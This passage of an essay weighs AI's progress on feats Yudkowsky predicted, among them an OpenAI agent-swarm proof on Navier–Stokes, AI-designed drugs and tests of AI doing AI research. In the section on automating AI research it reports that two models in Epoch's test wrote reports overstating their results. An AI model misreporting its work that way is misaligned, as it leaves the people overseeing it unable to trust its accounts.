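Ten weeks before Alpöge's announcement, OpenAI had settled another of the seven Millennium Prize Problems, each of which has a $1 million prize from the Clay Mathematics Institute. The question was whether, under the Navier–Stokes equations, a fluid that starts out moving smoothly could reach infinite speed at some point in a finite time, even though internal friction tends to smooth out its motion.

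OpenAI's system proved that this can happen, even if the fluid starts at rest and only a smooth force acts on it. In its solution, a vortex spirals inwards and stretches out like spaghetti, spinning faster as it shrinks, while its total energy stays finite. Real fluids consist of molecules and can't do this, so the result has no immediate practical use.

OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) describes how the company did the work. On 1 September, after hearing rumours that somebody had solved two Millennium problems, OpenAI set a new, unreleased model to work on all the open ones. "We didn't expect it to solve any," the researcher Noam Brown said, according to The Pioneer's *OpenAI says its AI has solved the Navier-Stokes Millennium Prize problem* (2026). Nearly 100 AI agents then settled a related question about frictionless fluids in about 50 hours. OpenAI's staff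 took this as a sign that Navier–Stokes was the most promising target, so they moved agents to it from the other problems and passed useful ideas between groups. The group that succeeded had about 10,000 agents running at once. It finished some 88 hours after the first agents started, and GPT-6 Astra needed another 17 hours to write the proof in Lean and check it.

If all 10,000 agents had run for the full 88 hours, their combined running time would be about 100 years. The computing cost several million dollars. That was about 1,000 times what OpenAI had spent on earlier mathematical results, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI claims to have solved Navier-Stokes problem*. Version 3 of the capability premise is that a superintelligence could do such things quickly and with few resources. The proof is therefore good evidence for the claim about speed, but weaker evidence for the claim about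 resources.

The agents also had a strong starting point in the work of Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa, two mathematicians in Madrid who had spent years on an unusual method that stacks infinitely many well-behaved solutions in layers. The combined solution reaches infinite speed, but in their version the force needed to produce it was no longer smooth. The remaining step was to do the same with a smooth force. Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math's $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems* (2026) reports that OpenAI relied heavily on their work, as did a rival team of Alpöge and Tristan Buckmaster of New York University. Charles Fefferman, who wrote the official description of the problem, told the magazine that Córdoba and Martínez-Zoroa were the heroes of the story.

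Buckmaster also asked whether OpenAI had trained its model on his and Alpöge's sessions with the company's tools. OpenAI replied that neither its researchers nor its agents had seen the pair's unpublished work. It said it couldn't rule out that anonymised data from their sessions had helped improve its models. In November Buckmaster and Alpöge published a stronger Navier–Stokes result of their own.

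In October OpenAI also released 706 significant mathematical results at once. People have had less and less to do in some of this work. A paper from August about the zeros of Riemann's function names Claude (2026) as its author. According to the paper, one person posed the problem and guided the investigation, while two others took responsibility for explaining the result.

### Mars and the forces of nature

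Robots were already on Mars in 2007, so Yudkowsky presumably meant a visit by people, which hasn't happened. In December 2025, though, NASA's Perseverance rover drove about 450 metres along routes that Claude had planned, after engineers had tested the commands on a simulated rover.

Better planning would help a human mission to Mars, but somebody still has to build and test the ship. Earth and Mars are well placed for the journey only about once every 26 months, and the trip usually takes more than six months. A superintelligence that finished a perfect design just after one launch window would have to wait about two years for the next.

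A grand unified theory, in the strict sense, would show that three of the basic forces of nature are really one. Physicists know how to invent such theories. In 1974, Howard Georgi and Sheldon Glashow proposed one that implied protons should very occasionally fall apart. Physicists watched enormous tanks of water for years without seeing this happen, which ruled out the simplest version of the theory. More complicated versions allow protons to last longer, and even a very clever theorist would need bigger tanks to test them.

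### The four cures

Since 2007, people have made more obvious progress against obesity than against any other disease on the list. In its main trial, the drug semaglutide reduced people's weight by about 15 percent, compared with 2 percent for a placebo, and American regulators approved it for weight loss in 2021. The drug came out of research on a gut hormone identified in the 1980s, and AI contributed almost nothing to it. It isn't a cure, because people in the trial had regained about two-thirds of the lost weight a year after they stopped taking it.

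The development of semaglutide counts both for and against Yudkowsky. His essay is about intelligence in general, including the human intelligence that produced the drug. But the work took more than thirty years and many laboratory animals and volunteers.

AI has helped more with finding cancer than with curing it. In a Swedish trial of more than 100,000 women, doctors who used AI to help read breast scans found 29 percent more cancers and had 44 percent less reading work.

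AI has also begun to design drugs. The best-known example is Insilico Medicine's rentosertib, for idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis, a disease that scars the lungs and mostly affects older people. AI chose the protein that the drug blocks and proposed the molecule. In a trial published in *Nature Medicine* in 2025, 71 patients in China took the drug or a placebo for 12 weeks. The 18 who took 60 milligrams once a day could breathe out an average of 98 millilitres more air at the end, while the 17 on placebo could breathe out an average of 20 millilitres less. These results are encouraging, but the phase 2a trial was designed mainly to test safety, and the groups were so small that the ranges of uncertainty overlapped.

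Zasocitinib, a pill for the skin disease psoriasis, is further along. In December 2025 its owner, Takeda, reported that the pill had succeeded in phase 3 trials, the last stage before a company asks for approval. Its designers used both physics simulations and machine learning, so people can reasonably disagree about whether AI designed it.

In 2020 a treatment for obsessive-compulsive disorder became one of the first drugs promoted as AI-designed to enter human trials, but its developers dropped it after phase 1, which mostly tests whether a drug is safe. In a 2024 review, Jayatunga and colleagues found that 80 to 90 percent of AI-discovered molecules had passed phase 1, well above the usual rate. Of the few that had reached phase 2, which tests whether a drug works, about 40 percent passed, which is close to normal. AI therefore seems to have become good at designing molecules that the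 body tolerates, but there's little sign so far that it is better than people at choosing which ones will treat a disease.

Nobody has shown that any treatment slows human ageing. In 2025 OpenAI and Retro Biosciences reported that a specialised AI model had redesigned some of the proteins that turn adult cells back into something like stem cells. In a dish, the new proteins produced signs of this change at more than 50 times the level that the natural ones did. But many things that rejuvenate cells in a dish would be useless or dangerous in a person.

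As for stupidity, AI can give people good answers without making them any cleverer. Hamsa Bastani and colleagues tested this with nearly a thousand high-school students in Turkey. Students who could use GPT-4 while practising mathematics did 48 percent better on the practice problems than students who couldn't, but 17 percent worse on a later exam taken without it. A version that gave hints instead of solutions mostly avoided the harm, but its users did no better in the exam than students who had practised without AI.

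### Can AI do AI research?

An AI that could do AI research might speed up progress on every feat on the list, though AI research wasn't listed itself. Good's argument for an intelligence explosion depends on AI being able to do this research.

Epoch AI, a research group, tested the most creative part of AI research in *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (October 2026). It asked two models to invent a training method as good as one that people had recently developed and that the models hadn't seen. The models ran thousands of dollars' worth of experiments. GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15 percent of the human method's gain and Claude Fable 5 achieved 2 percent, and both wrote reports that overstated their results. Two newer models did better but still didn't fully solve the task, even though they had already been exposed to the human method.

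AI does much better at smaller pieces of the work. In *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (November 2026), OpenAI estimated that when staff gave its agents research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, the agents completed 46 percent of them in October, up from 23 percent in March. The agents succeeded 79 percent of the time at monitoring training runs, but only 25 percent of the time at writing the code that runs finished models for users. Staff chose which tasks to hand over, so these figures don't mean that AI could do 46 percent of a researcher's job.

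### Is fast feedback the difference?

Mukunda explains the success in mathematics by arguing that intelligence achieves most where feedback is fast and clear. Yudkowsky reacted to the Riemann proof in a surprisingly similar way, expecting the methods behind it to make AI very good at "anything you can definitely test".

A good reason to expect this is that developers can train a model by giving it a problem, letting a program mark the answer, and adjusting the model to make successful approaches more likely. A computer that marks one proof a minute will mark nearly 1.6 million in three years, the time in which researchers might learn whether a single osteoporosis drug prevents fractures. Mathematicians also don't need a new laboratory for each attempt, so their work largely avoids the bottlenecks that Amodei listed.

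The seven promises fit this explanation fairly well. AI has delivered only the one that needs no physical experiment and that a computer can check. But several cases don't fit.

Epoch's test is the hardest to explain by slow feedback. Researchers can find out whether a new training method improves a model by running an experiment on a computer, without clinical trials or rocket launches. The models had this feedback and still fell far short of the human result. OpenAI's agents had similar trouble with the code for running models, though a programmer can usually find out quite quickly whether code works.

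P versus NP is another awkward case. This Millennium problem asks whether every problem whose solutions are easy to check is also easy to solve. Lean could check a proof as strictly as it checked the Riemann proof, but the problem is still open. That it remains open is weaker evidence than it looks, because OpenAI took agents off the other problems once Navier–Stokes looked promising. Before the Riemann proof, bettors on one market gave P versus NP a 5 percent chance of being solved before 2028. A week later they gave it more than 50 percent, which thezvi considered an overreaction.

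AI has also done well in some subjects that aren't abstract. It out-argues champion debaters, even though no program can verify that an argument will persuade somebody. AlphaFold succeeded in biology by learning from experiments that people had already done. For AI to do well, it may be enough that somebody has already collected the answers.

Fast feedback and not needing new experiments therefore seem to help a lot, but they don't guarantee success. The mathematical problems also had the advantage that people had stated them exactly, decades or even centuries earlier, and had worked out promising ways to attack them. Finished ideas were just as easy to check in Epoch's test, but instant checks don't help much without good ideas to submit, and the models had to decide for themselves which ideas were worth trying.

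### From mathematics to everything else

Yudkowsky saw the Riemann proof as a warning sign that people had named decades in advance. He compared it to a company announcing that it had made a million tons of uranium enriched to 15 percent, which is too low for a normal nuclear weapon but shows that the process works. He also pointed out that you can definitely test whether an AI has become better at making AI.

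The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel has come to hold a similar view. Earlier in 2026 he thought superintelligence was probably most of a decade away. In *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development* (November 2026), he wrote that he now expects AI to match the best human AI researchers within a couple of years and the best experts in every field by 2030. The speed of progress in mathematics was a major reason.

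The researcher Ege Erdil disagreed in a debate that Patel published two weeks later. Erdil saw only about a 20 percent chance that an intelligence explosion would produce AI better than any human expert before 2029, and his median estimate for the full automation of work was 2040. Understanding AI raises a more general doubt about whether the ability to solve the hardest math problems would carry over to tasks like planning a wedding.

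The mathematical results should make everyone less confident about what AI can't do. Tao knows the subject as well as anyone, and his guess for the Riemann hypothesis was off by 24 years. Sceptics who say AI won't invent a great training method could easily make the same mistake, especially since Epoch tested weaker models than the ones companies now use internally.

But Patel's forecast covers every field, and mathematics is unusually poor evidence about fields that depend on experiments. Patel expects AI to match the best experts in medicine by 2030. If AI designed a pill in January 2027 that slowed ageing, and the trials took seven years, nobody would know that it worked until 2034.
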